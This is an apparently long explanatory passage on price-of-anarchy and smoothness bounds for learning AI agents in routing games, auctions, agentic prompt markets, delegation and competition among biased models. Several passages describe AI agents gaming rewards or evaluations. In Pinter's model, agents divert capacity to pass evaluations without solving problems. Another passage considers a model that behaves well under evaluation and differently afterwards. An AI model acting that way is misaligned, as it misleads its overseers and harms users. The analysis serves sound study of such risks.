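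Learning does not correct a wrong objective. If agents learn from distorted costs, the same derivation works with the refined smoothness condition of Chandan and colleagues. Experience shrinks the regret term, but λ and μ still reflect the distortion. Even after learning perfectly, the navigation agents that ignore fuel and wear worth c hours could leave people with 1 + c times the optimal cost.

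These guarantees also depend on the choice of social cost. Suppose that a hundred agents share a hundred identical links, and that the social cost is the load on the busiest link. In each round, ten random agents use one random link, and the other ninety each have a link to themselves. An agent's average cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Always using the same link would cost it 1.99, so no agent has any regret. But the busiest link carries ten agents in every round, while at the optimum it would carry one. If all the agents chose links at random, which is a Nash equilibrium, it would carry about four on average. Blum and colleagues proved that for n links, the ratio of the busiest link's load to the optimum can grow at least in proportion to √n, much faster than the ratio for Nash equilibria. The smoothness bound of 5/2 applies to the sum of the agents' costs, which here is 1.9 times the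 optimum.

Low regret can also protect an individual agent. Blum and colleagues consider sellers who choose a location every day and compete for passing customers. A seller with vanishing regret gets at least half of an equal share of the sales, whatever the other sellers do.

### Faster learning

With standard methods, an agent's total regret grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing its average regret to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. No method can guarantee a better rate against an opponent that sets costs to mislead the learner. Other learners are easier to predict than such an opponent because they usually change their behaviour gradually.

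Syrgkanis and colleagues used this fact in 2015 to design "optimistic" methods, in which each agent acts as if the next round will resemble the last. When all agents learn this way, the sum of their regrets stays below a constant, no matter how many rounds they play. Reducing the regret term in the welfare bound to a tenth then takes only ten times as many rounds. However, an individual agent's regret could grow as T^(1/4) over T rounds, and this guarantee required different settings from those that kept the sum bounded.

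*Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) adds a rule that adjusts each agent's learning rate during play. The rule keeps agents from getting so far ahead of their best fixed action that the others fall behind. Over T rounds, each agent's regret then grows only as log T, while the sum of all agents' regrets remains constant. The agents do not need to know one another's payoffs, and they can use different versions of the method. If the other agents are adversarial, an agent's regret still grows no faster than about √T.

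The welfare bound depends only on the sum of the regrets, so the main gain for welfare came in 2015. Lower individual regret gives each principal more reason to keep using the method. But faster learning does not change the long-run limit λ/(1 − μ), and the guarantees of faster rates depend on everyone using a compatible method. A platform could require its agents to use one, but firms that deploy agents independently might choose other methods.

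### Changing populations

A fixed action is a weak standard of comparison when conditions change. Suppose that using server A has a cost of 1 per round and using server B has a cost of 2. After 1,000 rounds, new agents arrive and raise A's cost to 3 for the next 1,000 rounds, while B's stays at 2. An agent that always uses A has a total cost of 4,000. Always using B would have given the same total, so the agent has no regret, even though switching to B when the new agents arrived would have reduced its total to 3,000.

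Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos studied agents that have low regret over every stretch of time. In their model, each player has some probability of leaving in any round, and an arbitrary new player replaces it. The optimum shifts as players come and go, and an agent has to adapt whenever its own part of the optimum changes. They showed that many games have a nearly optimal arrangement that changes little when one player replaces another, so most agents do not have to adapt to each arrival. Their proof uses differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much any one person's data can affect a result. In these games, average welfare stays close to the usual guarantee even with frequent turnover.

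In their model, players leave independently of one another. If a developer updates the AI model behind thousands of agents, many players change at once, and the guarantee may not hold until the agents have adapted.

### Games in which the state changes

In a Markov game, the agents' actions affect a state, such as the condition of a shared machine, that carries over to the next round. Each agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing its action based on the state. A good guarantee for each round on its own implies little about the game as a whole.

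Suppose that two agents each earn 1 per round in a low state and 10 per round in a high state. The state starts low and becomes permanently high only if both agents give up their earnings in the same round to invest. An agent that invests alone loses 1 and the state stays low, so never investing is an equilibrium. It also maximises earnings in any single round that starts in the low state. But if each round counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, never investing is worth 10 to each agent, while both investing in the first round is worth 90 to each. The equilibrium therefore achieves only a ninth of the optimum, and this share falls towards zero as earnings in the high state rise.

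Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, apply the smoothness condition to whole policies instead of single actions. Let Vᵢ(π) be agent i's expected discounted reward under the policies π, and let V(π) be the sum over all agents. They require that, for all policies π and π* and from every starting state,

Σᵢ Vᵢ(π*ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·V(π*) − μ·V(π).

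Every equilibrium then achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best possible total, by the same proof as before. In the investment example, if only one agent adopts the optimal policy, it keeps investing and earns nothing, so the condition holds only for values of λ and μ that guarantee at most a ninth of the best possible total. Chen, Zhang and Doan show that a game is smooth if one agent's choices have only a limited effect on the other agents' rewards and on the next state.

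*Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) covers a more favourable case, in which each agent's state depends only on its own actions. For example, each robot in a group might control only its own position, even if its rewards depend on where the others are. If one robot switches to the policy it would follow at the optimum, it visits the same places as it would there, and the other robots' movements don't change. Summing the smoothness inequality for single rounds then gives a smoothness inequality for the whole game, so the single-round guarantee carries over. The investment example lacks this property because both agents share one state.

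Less is known about agents that are still learning in Markov games. Chen, Zhang and Doan prove a welfare bound for a learning process in Markov potential games, where a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its policy. At each step, all agents work out an improved policy, but only the agent with the largest gain adopts its new one. They note that simultaneous updates are harder to analyse. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that an agent that treats the others as part of its environment faces an ordinary single-agent problem only while their policies stay fixed. Guarantees for single-agent learning therefore no longer apply when all agents learn at once.

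### Where learning departs from the theory

Piliouras and colleagues argue that equilibria and regret are poor guides to how learning agents behave. Their results are consistent with the smoothness theorem. Some suggest that its bounds are too pessimistic, and others concern agents or costs that do not meet its assumptions.

**Unstable worst cases.** As noted earlier, learners almost never reach the exact worst-case equilibria of congestion games. To see why in the three-player game, let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 take their short options. The long option then costs player 0 2(q₁ + q₂) more than the short one. The two options cost the same only if players 1 and 2 never take their short options, so even a little experimentation leads learners away from the bad equilibrium. The bound of 5/2 still holds for such learners, but it is pessimistic.

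How pessimistic the price of anarchy is depends on where the agents start. In the earlier variant where each v resource costs 0.9 per user, the long option costs player 0 an extra 1.9(q₁ + q₂) − 0.1, which can be negative. If every player takes the short option less than about 2.6 per cent of the time, all three prefer the long one and move towards the bad equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues consider such starting points negligible. This is reasonable if agents start at random, but copies of one trained model might all start out strongly favouring the long option.

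As shown earlier, the bound of 5/2 does not apply, and the ratio has no upper limit, if the constant b in a cost ax + b can be negative. Piliouras and colleagues also examine whether an average over starting points is more informative than the worst case. In one of their two-agent games, each agent has a cost of 1 at the better equilibrium and w at the worse one, so the price of anarchy is w. If the agents start at random and learn gradually, their expected cost is less than twice the optimum, however large w is. When w = 2, they end up at the worse equilibrium about 26 per cent of the time, so their average cost is about 1.26 times the optimum.

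Subtracting 0.99 from every cost in this game would not change the agents' behaviour, but it would raise the average ratio from 1.26 to about 27. The average ratio is therefore just as sensitive as the worst-case ratio to where zero cost is set.

An action is strictly dominated if some other action is better whatever the other agents do. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in some congestion and valid utility games, agents can play strictly dominated actions in every round and still have vanishing regret.

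In the earlier example, two drivers each have a cost of 1 when alone in a lane and 2 when they share. Now each can also burn fuel, which adds 0.4 to that driver's cost and brings no benefit. If the drivers take opposite lanes, swap every round and always burn the fuel, each has a cost of 1.4 per round. A driver who instead stayed in one lane and burned nothing would share the lane half the time, for an average cost of 1.5. Neither driver therefore has regret, even though both waste fuel in every round.

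The welfare bound still holds here, since the total cost is only 1.4 times the optimum. The low-regret condition also limits the waste, because a driver who burned fuel worth more than 0.5 would have regret. But an agent can have low regret without acting sensibly. The proof relies on algorithms built to behave this way, and more natural ones may avoid the problem. For example, drivers using multiplicative weights with feedback on every option would soon stop burning fuel, because burning it always raises the cost of taking a lane.

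Swap regret is a stricter measure that also counts what an agent would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Agents with vanishing swap regret give up strictly dominated actions, but their behaviour can still be chaotic, as Piliouras and colleagues show in a game with six agents. In a smooth game, the bound on average cost would still apply to such agents, but the cost of a particular round could be very hard to predict.

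The bound is also too loose for low-regret learners in some games, because it permits outcomes that they would not stay in for long. If 100 agents choose between two identical servers, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its server, then each has a cost of 100 when they all choose the same one. This is twice the optimal cost, so it satisfies the bound of 5/2. But an agent that tossed a coin to choose its server each round would have an average cost of at most 50.5, even if the other 99 worked together to harm it.

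A large population of learners can do far worse than the bound if they react too strongly to recent delays. Suppose two identical roads each take x^p hours to travel when a share x of the drivers uses that road. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, with an average journey of 1/2^p hours. All drivers use multiplicative weights with the same fixed step size. If the step is too large, a slightly busier road loses so many drivers that the other road becomes busier than the first one was, and the imbalance grows. With a very large step, almost everyone takes the same road one day and the other road the next.

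The average journey then takes about an hour, which is 2^p times the optimum. For p = 4 this ratio is 16, compared with a price of anarchy bound of 2.15 for delays of degree 4. For p = 10 the ratio is 1,024, compared with a bound of about 3.5.

The bound does not apply here because the drivers have high regret. Someone who always took the first road would find it full on half of the days and almost empty on the others, so their journey would average half an hour. Each learner therefore has an average regret of about half an hour, which does not shrink with time. A planner who looked only at the average delay on each road would miss the problem, because both roads average half an hour.

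Smaller steps can reduce regret. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved that routing with vanishing regret approaches an equilibrium, at a rate that depends on the players' regret and on the steepest delay in the network. They also showed that price of anarchy bounds apply to the resulting approximate equilibria. But regret has to be small relative to the optimal cost. For p = 10, the best average journey takes about 0.001 hours, so an average regret of 0.01 hours is ten times the optimum.

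Piliouras and colleagues estimate that the time needed to reach a given relative accuracy grows at least in proportion to m^(2p), where m is the number of routes. For two routes and p = 10, this factor is about a million. Choosing a good step size also requires knowing the total traffic and how steeply delays rise, which independent agents may not know.

Other learning rules may also leave agents with regret. Agents that respond only to the latest outcome can continue to have regret indefinitely, as in the sink equilibria described earlier. In fictitious play, each agent best responds to how often the others have used each action so far. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016), this method is known to converge to an equilibrium, and so to have vanishing regret, only in special cases such as potential games. A designer who wants to use a welfare bound therefore needs evidence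 of how much regret the agents' particular learning method leaves in conditions like those they will face.

### Q-learning on Braess's network

High regret can leave a group better off. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025), simulated drivers did better than at equilibrium because they failed to minimise their own travel times.

The drivers choose among three routes called up, down and cross. If the shares of drivers on these routes are u, d and c, the journey takes 1 + u + c hours on the up route, 1 + d + c on the down route and 1 + c on the cross route. The cross route is never slower than the others, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and needs 2 hours. At the optimum, half the drivers take the up route and half take the down route, and everyone needs 1.5 hours. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3. Without the cross route, the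 drivers would reach the optimum by themselves, so adding it makes everyone's journey longer, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

Carissimo and colleagues simulated 100 agents that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent kept an estimate of the travel time on each route. It took the route with the lowest estimate 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picked one at random. After each journey, it moved its estimate for the route it took a fraction α of the way towards the actual time. Each simulation lasted 100,000 rounds, with 40 repetitions for each combination of settings.

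The agents never settled. Their average travel time repeatedly dropped sharply from around the equilibrium level, then gradually climbed back. Travel time averaged over a whole run was lowest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, and slow learners stayed closer to the equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to outdated estimates, since an agent learns nothing about the routes it does not take. When agents received immediate feedback about those routes too, the cycles disappeared and performance got worse.

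The agents did better than at equilibrium, but the equilibrium is the worst possible outcome of this game because no route ever takes more than 2 hours. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect Q-learning to beat the equilibrium in games where worse outcomes are possible.

The improvement also depends on the agents having regret. The average journey takes 1 + c + u² + d² hours, while an agent that always took the cross route would need about 1 + c. The agents' average regret is therefore about u² + d², which is half an hour at the optimum. If their regret vanished, almost everyone would take the cross route and the average journey would again take 2 hours.

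Individual designers have a reason to change their agents' settings. Carissimo and colleagues found that when all the other agents use α = 0.6, a single agent does best with α at about 0.01. When the others learn slowly, it does best by learning fast. No common setting is stable, and the settings designers would choose for their own benefit improve little or not at all on the equilibrium. An agent also gains by using information about the routes it did not take, although the group does worse when everyone has this information. A traffic authority that set α for every vehicle might preserve the benefit, but with competing developers it would be safer to plan for the full 2 hours.

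## Auctions and markets in which AI agents compete

When AI agents make payments in a market, one party gains what another loses, so an auction loses welfare only if the item doesn't go to the bidder who values it most. Smoothness arguments show that this loss is at most about 37 per cent when the winner pays its own bid, and much less when bidders are closely matched. These guarantees cover the bidders and the seller. Whether competition also protects the people who use AI agents depends mainly on whether the agents are misaligned in different directions.

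### Smoothness with payments

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, each agent i has a value vᵢ for an item and submits a bid bᵢ without seeing the other bids. The highest bidder wins and earns vᵢ − bᵢ, and the others earn nothing. To make a profit, agents bid less than their values, and some lower their bids more than others. If an agent with a value of 10 bids 5 and an agent with a value of 7 bids 6, the second agent wins and welfare is 7 instead of 10.

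Welfare is the winner's value, which equals the agents' payoffs plus the seller's revenue R. Syrgkanis and Tardos built this fact into a version of smoothness for auctions in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012). Each agent needs an alternative bid bᵢ* such that, whatever the bids b,

Σᵢ Πᵢ(bᵢ*, b₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·W(o) − μ·R(b).

At an equilibrium, the agents' payoffs add up to at least the left side. Adding the revenue gives a welfare of at least λ·W(o) + (1 − μ)·R(b), so the guarantee is λ when μ = 1. Ordinary smoothness would have W(b) in place of R(b), which would count the seller's revenue as lost and halve the guarantee.

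*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* gives a short proof for λ = 1/2. Let p be the highest bid, and suppose the agent with the highest value v bids v/2 instead. If it wins, it earns v/2. If it loses, it earns 0, and p is at least v/2. Either way, its payoff is at least v/2 − p. The other agents can also bid half their values, which never loses them money, so the payoffs add up to at least v/2 − p.

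A random bid gives a better constant. Suppose the agent draws its bid b from between 0 and (1 − 1/e)·v, with probability density 1/(v − b), so that higher bids are more likely. A winning bid earns v − b, which cancels the density, so the expected payoff is the length of the part of the range above the highest rival bid. That length is at least (1 − 1/e)·v − p, which gives λ = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) proves that no other way of randomising the bid gives a better constant. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) also states the result as its reciprocal, a price of anarchy of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

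Because the alternative bid depends only on the agent's own value, the guarantee holds when agents don't know one another's values, when those values are correlated, and when agents learn to bid with vanishing regret. It also holds when a seller auctions many items separately at the same time, if each bidder has diminishing returns from additional items.

### Independent values

If all agents draw their values independently from the same distribution, the agent with the highest value always wins at equilibrium. Welfare losses arise when the distributions differ. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) gives an example in which Alice always values the item at 1, while Bob's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If Alice's bid were predictable, Bob could sometimes bid slightly more and win, so at equilibrium she bids a random amount between 1/2 and 3/4. When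 Bob's value is 3/4, he bids 2/3 and wins 55 per cent of the time. Overall he wins a quarter of the auctions, but mostly when his value is close to hers, so the welfare loss is only 3.7 per cent of the optimum.

Jin and Lu proved that when agents draw their values independently, every equilibrium achieves at least 1 − 1/e² (about 86.5 per cent) of the optimum. They started from an arbitrary equilibrium and changed it step by step, never improving its efficiency, until they reached the worst case. This proof does not use smoothness. In the worst case, one agent has a value of 1 and competes with many weaker agents. Each weaker agent has almost no chance of winning, but together they win often enough to cause the loss.

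The better guarantee does not automatically apply to learning agents, whose bids can become correlated over time. For coarse correlated equilibria, the exact guarantee is 1 − 1/e, even in a single auction.

### Agents that bid for prompts

In an agentic market, AI agents bid for each prompt a user submits. The winner pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. An agent's value for a prompt is the expected reward minus the cost of answering. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google DeepMind, argue in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* that such markets should lose much less than 37 per cent. Like Jin and Lu, they call the guaranteed share the price of anarchy.

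Their main reason is that several models can usually answer a prompt well. Suppose at least two agents always value the prompt at a share f or more of the average highest value. Trivedi and colleagues call this a competitive floor. The winning bid can't stay below the floor, because a losing agent with a value above it could then profit by bidding slightly more. Welfare is therefore at least f, and the usual guarantee applies to the remaining 1 − f. The total is

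f + (1 − 1/e)(1 − f) = (1 − 1/e) + f/e.

With f = 0.5, the guarantee rises from 63 to 82 per cent.

On an unusual prompt, perhaps only one model can do well. An agent that expects this to happen sometimes will bid less, and it can't always tell when a rival is present. Trivedi and colleagues therefore let the floor fail with probability ε and require m agents to reach it the rest of the time. The guarantee becomes

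(1 − 1/e) + f·(1/e − S),

where S is a penalty that grows with ε and shrinks as m rises. If S exceeds 1/e, the floor adds nothing. With two competitors, this happens once the floor fails on more than about 7 per cent of prompts. For f = 0.9 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the guarantee is 63 per cent with two competitors, 74 per cent with four and 84 per cent with sixteen.

A platform can create a floor by entering its own model, announcing that model's value for each prompt and bidding that amount. The guarantee is then (1 − 1/e) + f/e, where f is now the average value of the platform's model divided by the average highest value. This floor only has to hold on average, not on every prompt.

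Trivedi and colleagues also prove that the guarantee of 1 − 1/e² almost holds if values are almost independent once everyone has seen the prompt. Such near-independence is plausible if models succeed or fail together mainly because some prompts are harder than others. But their main theorem gives no formula for how quickly the guarantee falls as the remaining correlation grows.

Trivedi and colleagues tested the bounds on EmbedLLM, a dataset of scored answers from 112 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. They used 110 of the models as agents and set each one's value for a prompt to its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost proportional to its size. Each agent knew its own value and which of 20 groups the prompt belonged to. For each market, they computed a typical approximate equilibrium and an adversarial one. In the adversarial equilibrium, agents chose the bids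 that were worst for welfare while still keeping at least 95 per cent of their best possible profit.

With all 110 models bidding, the auction achieved 99.2 per cent of the optimum at the typical equilibrium and 98.8 per cent at the adversarial one. The guarantee for this market was 79.9 per cent. Sending each group of prompts to the model that was best for it on average achieved 89.4 per cent, and using a single model for everything achieved 78.1 per cent. This comparison favours the auction because the bidders had information about their value for each individual prompt, which the simpler rules lacked.

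Smaller markets lost more welfare when one agent had no close rival. The table shows losses at the adversarial equilibrium for four groups of four models with almost the same optimal welfare.

| Models in the market | Average gap between best and second-best value | Winner's bid below its value by | Largest loss the bound allows | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar generalists | 7.7% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 0.4% |
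| Four generalists with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 27.4% | 1.2% |
| Two generalists, two weaker models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| One generalist, three weaker models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 29.9% | 5.1% |

Adding a second generalist cut the loss from 5.1 to 0.8 per cent. Random selections of models also did well. Even among the selections with the weakest guarantees (63 to 64 per cent), only one market in a thousand achieved less than about 82 per cent of the optimum.

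The simulation measures welfare with the same estimates that the agents use to bid, so it contains no overconfident agents. In a real market, an agent that overestimates the quality of its own answers would win too often.

### Whose welfare the auction measures

Trivedi and colleagues measure welfare as the bidders' profits plus the platform's revenue. They assume that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so users' surplus is always zero and the measure does not capture users' welfare. The reward might come from a user's thumbs-up, a set of software tests or an automated grader. If an agent learns to earn more reward with answers that are worse for the user, it will value the prompt more and win more often. The auction could then be 99 per cent efficient and still send most prompts to the agents that are best at exploiting the reward.

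They also exclude side benefits to the winner, such as income from placing an advertisement in the answer. Suppose agent 1's answer is worth 0.8 after costs and agent 2's is worth 0.6, but agent 2 would also earn 0.5 from a hotel it recommends. Agent 2 then values the prompt at 1.1 and can outbid agent 1, although its answer is worth less.

Small side benefits can reduce welfare only by a limited amount. If side benefits add at most a share δ to any agent's value, the auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best total that includes them. The winner's value without its side benefit is at least 1/(1 + δ) of its value with it, so welfare without side benefits is at least (1 − 1/e)/(1 + δ) of the best possible, or 42 per cent for δ = 0.5. If an agent can earn advertising income from a worthless answer, both δ and the welfare loss are unbounded.

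### Automated ad bidders

Automated agents handle over 80 per cent of online advertising traffic, according to Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues in *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets*. Many of these agents maximise the total value of the ads they win, rather than profit, subject to a return constraint. In its simplest form, the constraint is that an agent's total payments may not exceed the total value it wins.

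This objective lets an agent use the surplus from one item to overpay for another. Suppose agent 1 values item A at 1 and item B at 0.01, while agent 2 values only B, at 0.99. Nobody else wants A, so agent 1 gets it for almost nothing. It can then bid 1 for B and still satisfy its constraint. Agent 2 cannot match that bid without paying more than B is worth to it. Agent 1 therefore wins both items, and welfare is 1.01 instead of 1.99.

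The loss can't be much larger than this. Suppose all agents maximise value, have no budgets and don't randomise their bids. If an agent loses an item that it would win at the optimum, the price must be at least the agent's value for the item. Otherwise the agent could have bought it without breaking its return constraint. So the lost items' optimal value is at most the total revenue, and the return constraints keep total revenue at or below the equilibrium welfare. The items that went to the right agents are also worth at most the equilibrium welfare. The optimum is therefore at most twice the equilibrium welfare, which is a price of anarchy of 2 in Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues' convention, or a guaranteed share of 1/2.

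If some agents maximise value and others maximise profit, the price of anarchy rises to 2.188, so equilibrium welfare can fall to about 46 per cent of the optimum. As with altruistic and selfish drivers, the mixture can do worse than either group alone, since the price of anarchy is 2 for value maximisers and 1.58 for profit maximisers. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues describe intermediate agents with a type t between 0 and 1, who maximise value minus t times their payments. When pure value maximisers are present, the price of anarchy stays at 2 until the highest type exceeds about 0.797, then rises smoothly to 2.188 when the highest type is 1. The proof derives a smoothness inequality for each type and balances them using the return constraint. The bounds extend to coarse correlated equilibria and to agents with budgets.

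The bounds for advertisers with budgets use a different welfare measure, liquid welfare, which caps each advertiser's benefit at its budget. Suppose an ad slot is worth 100 to a charity with a budget of 10, and 20 to a company with a budget of 1,000. Liquid welfare is 10 if the charity gets the slot and 20 if the company does. It reflects what advertisers can pay rather than how much they benefit, and it leaves out the people who see the ads.

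Minimum prices based on good predictions of the agents' values improve the guarantee, which approaches full efficiency as the predictions become more accurate. In the example, a minimum price of 0.9 for item A would leave agent 1 with at most 0.11 to spend on item B, so agent 2 would win that item.

### Choosing among misaligned agents' proposals

A user who asks several AI agents for a solution may be unable to pay or fine them, but can choose among their proposals. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) studied the case of one agent, which finds several solutions and proposes the one it likes best. The principal, here the user, announces in advance which solutions it will accept. If it sets a suitable minimum quality, it can expect at least half of what it would get by choosing the best solution itself. To set this minimum, the principal has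 to know how good the agent's solutions are likely to be.

Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, add competition to delegation. Each agent earns something only if the principal selects its proposal. If the agents know one another's solutions, the agent with the best solution has to propose one at least as good as its strongest rival's best. Suppose three agents each find five solutions, whose values to the principal are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The best of the fifteen is worth 0.94 on average, and the strongest rival's best is worth 0.85. The principal therefore gets at least 0.85 on average by picking the best proposal, even if it knows nothing about the agents' preferences.

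This protection disappears if one agent is much more capable than the others, because it can propose almost anything and still win. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that a principal without prior knowledge of the agents can lose nearly everything. Even a principal with that knowledge can't guarantee more than half of the optimum in general, which is the same limit as with one agent.

Competition among equally capable agents can also fail if they do not know one another's solutions and their interests conflict with the principal's. Each agent may then propose whichever of its solutions is worst for the principal, because it gains so much if that solution wins. In the example with three agents, the principal would get the best of these three proposals, worth 0.29 on average.

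*ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to design a system of language models. Three agent models each generate several answers to a problem and submit one. A principal model ranks the submissions, and the agents adjust their choices over repeated rounds. An agent's reward is its rank score multiplied by its confidence in the answer. To exclude the failures above, the paper assumes that the agents are equally capable and that their utilities are not negatively correlated with the principal's. It also assumes that no agent submits an answer when it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal and better for one of them.

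Under these assumptions, several agents serve the principal at least as well as one agent with the same total number of answers. In a second result, the principal can get the best answer of all, but the theorem assumes that agents will accept much less utility than they could get. Utilities run from −1 to 1, and with three agents, each may have to accept up to 1.35 less. This figure falls only to 0.79 as the number of agents grows.

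In experiments on three sets of mathematics problems, ALIGN was 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. Average correlations between the principal's and the agents' utilities ranged from 0.16 to 0.51, but in one set, one agent's correlation was positive on only 66 per cent of the problems. The agents differed in which answers they were confident about, and none had a reason to mislead the principal, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents with conflicting goals.

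### When different biases cancel out

AI providers may care about what users do even when users choose a rival's model. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that competition can then protect a user even if every model is misaligned. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's utility. The user's utility lies approximately in the convex hull of the providers' utilities if there are nonnegative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

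|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In other words, some weighted average of the providers' objectives matches the user's, up to a constant and an error of ε.

Collina and colleagues give the example of medical models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose half the patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug is worth 0.9 to a patient and the wrong one 0.6. Each company's model can identify which drug a patient needs, but its objective adds 0.4 whenever the doctor prescribes that company's drug. If only company A's model is available, it always recommends A, because wrongly prescribing A scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 under its objective and correctly prescribing B scores only 0.9. Patients then get 0.75 on average, the same as if the doctor guessed.

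With both models on the market, the average of their objectives adds 0.2 whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the biases cancel out and ε is 0. Suppose each model still recommends only its own company's drug, and the doctor uses company A's model. Company B gets 0.75 on average. If company B offered an honest model, the doctor would switch to it, and company B would get 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The biased outcome is therefore not an equilibrium, and patients get 0.9 at every equilibrium.

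The general theorem concerns a user who evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one. At every equilibrium, this user gets at least what a perfectly aligned model would provide, minus 2ε. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the user gets less than this. Any provider could attract the user by offering the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer.
2. At an equilibrium, no provider gains from doing so. The weighted average of the providers' utilities is therefore no higher under the aligned model than at the equilibrium.
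3. This average differs from the user's utility by at most ε in each case, apart from the constant. The user's utility at the equilibrium is therefore within 2ε of the aligned level after all.

Like a smoothness proof, this argument uses one alternative for each agent. But here any provider can bring about the whole optimum by switching alone, so poor coordination causes no loss.

Competition does not correct a bias that all the models share. Suppose half of all patients need surgery and half need rest. The right treatment is worth 1, unnecessary surgery 0.7 and withheld surgery 0.2. Every model's objective adds 0.5 for surgery, so for patients who need rest, surgery scores 1.2 and rest scores 1. All the models recommend surgery to everyone, and no provider gains by offering an honest model. Patients get 0.85 on average instead of 1, however many such models compete. The loss is 0.15, within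 the theorem's bound of 0.5 for ε = 0.25.

A large enough market would satisfy the condition if the models' errors were independent and averaged out to zero, but models trained on similar data may well share biases. Even with independent errors that average out to zero, Collina and colleagues' formula requires 415 models for ten actions and ten states to ensure an ε of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent probability.

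They tested the condition by measuring how closely a weighted average of models could match a target. In one test, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 versions of a prompt, and the target was its judgements under the original prompt. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single version. When the target was average human film ratings, the reduction was about 71 per cent. Weighted averages of nine language models also matched individual people's survey answers better than any one model did. These results are average errors, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error, so they do not show how much a user could lose.

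Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small markets with up to six providers. The user always got at least what the theorem guarantees, and in some cases got exactly that. Adding a second provider usually helped the user considerably.

The result for a user who consults all the models before each decision needs stronger assumptions. One version assumes that a perfectly aligned model could teach the user the best action. Another lets the user learn approximately through conversation, but its guarantee is far from practical. With two actions and a 1 per cent chance of failure, reducing just one of its error terms to 0.1 takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ rounds of conversation.

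All these theorems assume that providers commit to a model and that the user can accurately judge how useful each model is. A model that behaves well during evaluation and differently afterwards would violate both assumptions.

### The limits of market discipline

Competition in product markets could also restrain AI agents that work inside firms. In Pinter's model, each firm's agent divides computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent values the firm's expected profit plus a score from the unauthorised task. Every agent has this second motive, so the misalignment does not cancel out across firms.

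When agents divert capacity, firms demand less labour, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives each agent some reason to divert less. Suppose output is proportional to labour to the power 0.6 and useful AI work to the power 0.3. If all agents halve their useful work, the profit from a small increase in that work rises by 62 per cent when wages adjust, but by only 19 per cent when wages are fixed.

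But diversion also raises the probability of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the economy's output. The loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive relative to diversion. If the extra diversion created a 50 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent of output, firms would keep on average only 60 per cent of their profits. The return on useful work would then be 1.62 × 0.6 = 0.97 times what it was before, so lower wages would no longer discourage diversion. This feedback is why the model can have a second equilibrium with high diversion.

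Firms may also buy too much AI capacity, because each ignores its effect on wages and on the common risk. Pinter shows that a small coordinated cut can then make people better off. In an example with two sectors, however, the market invests too little in one of them. More AI capacity in that sector would make the other sector's product relatively scarce and raise its price, which would lead the other sector's agents to do more useful work. A charge on AI capacity could therefore help in one sector and do harm in the other.

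Verification has a similar side effect. When all firms spend more on it, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly offsets the gain. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still reduce both diversion and the common risk without reducing useful output. A single firm has too little reason to make this shift, because most of the reduction in risk would benefit others.

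## What a bound assumes and what it leaves out

A price of anarchy bound covers a group of AI agents only if the agents and their environment satisfy the assumptions of its proof. Smoothness bounds need four conditions:

- The game belongs to a known class, and the agents cannot change its rules.
- The players' costs add up to at least the social cost (or their payoffs to at most the welfare), or the refined condition of Chandan and colleagues holds.
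- Costs or values are never negative.
- The agents are at an equilibrium or have little regret.

An operator can at least partly check most of these four conditions. Even when all four hold, the ratio describes only total welfare. It leaves out how the loss is divided among people, how often the worst case occurs and whether anyone can reverse the damage.

### A known and fixed game

The first condition for the bound of 5/2 is that delays have the form ax + b, with a and b nonnegative. The operator of a group of shared servers can test this by measuring delays at different loads. The tests have to include every load the agents could cause, because a server's delay may rise in a straight line up to 80 users and then climb steeply.

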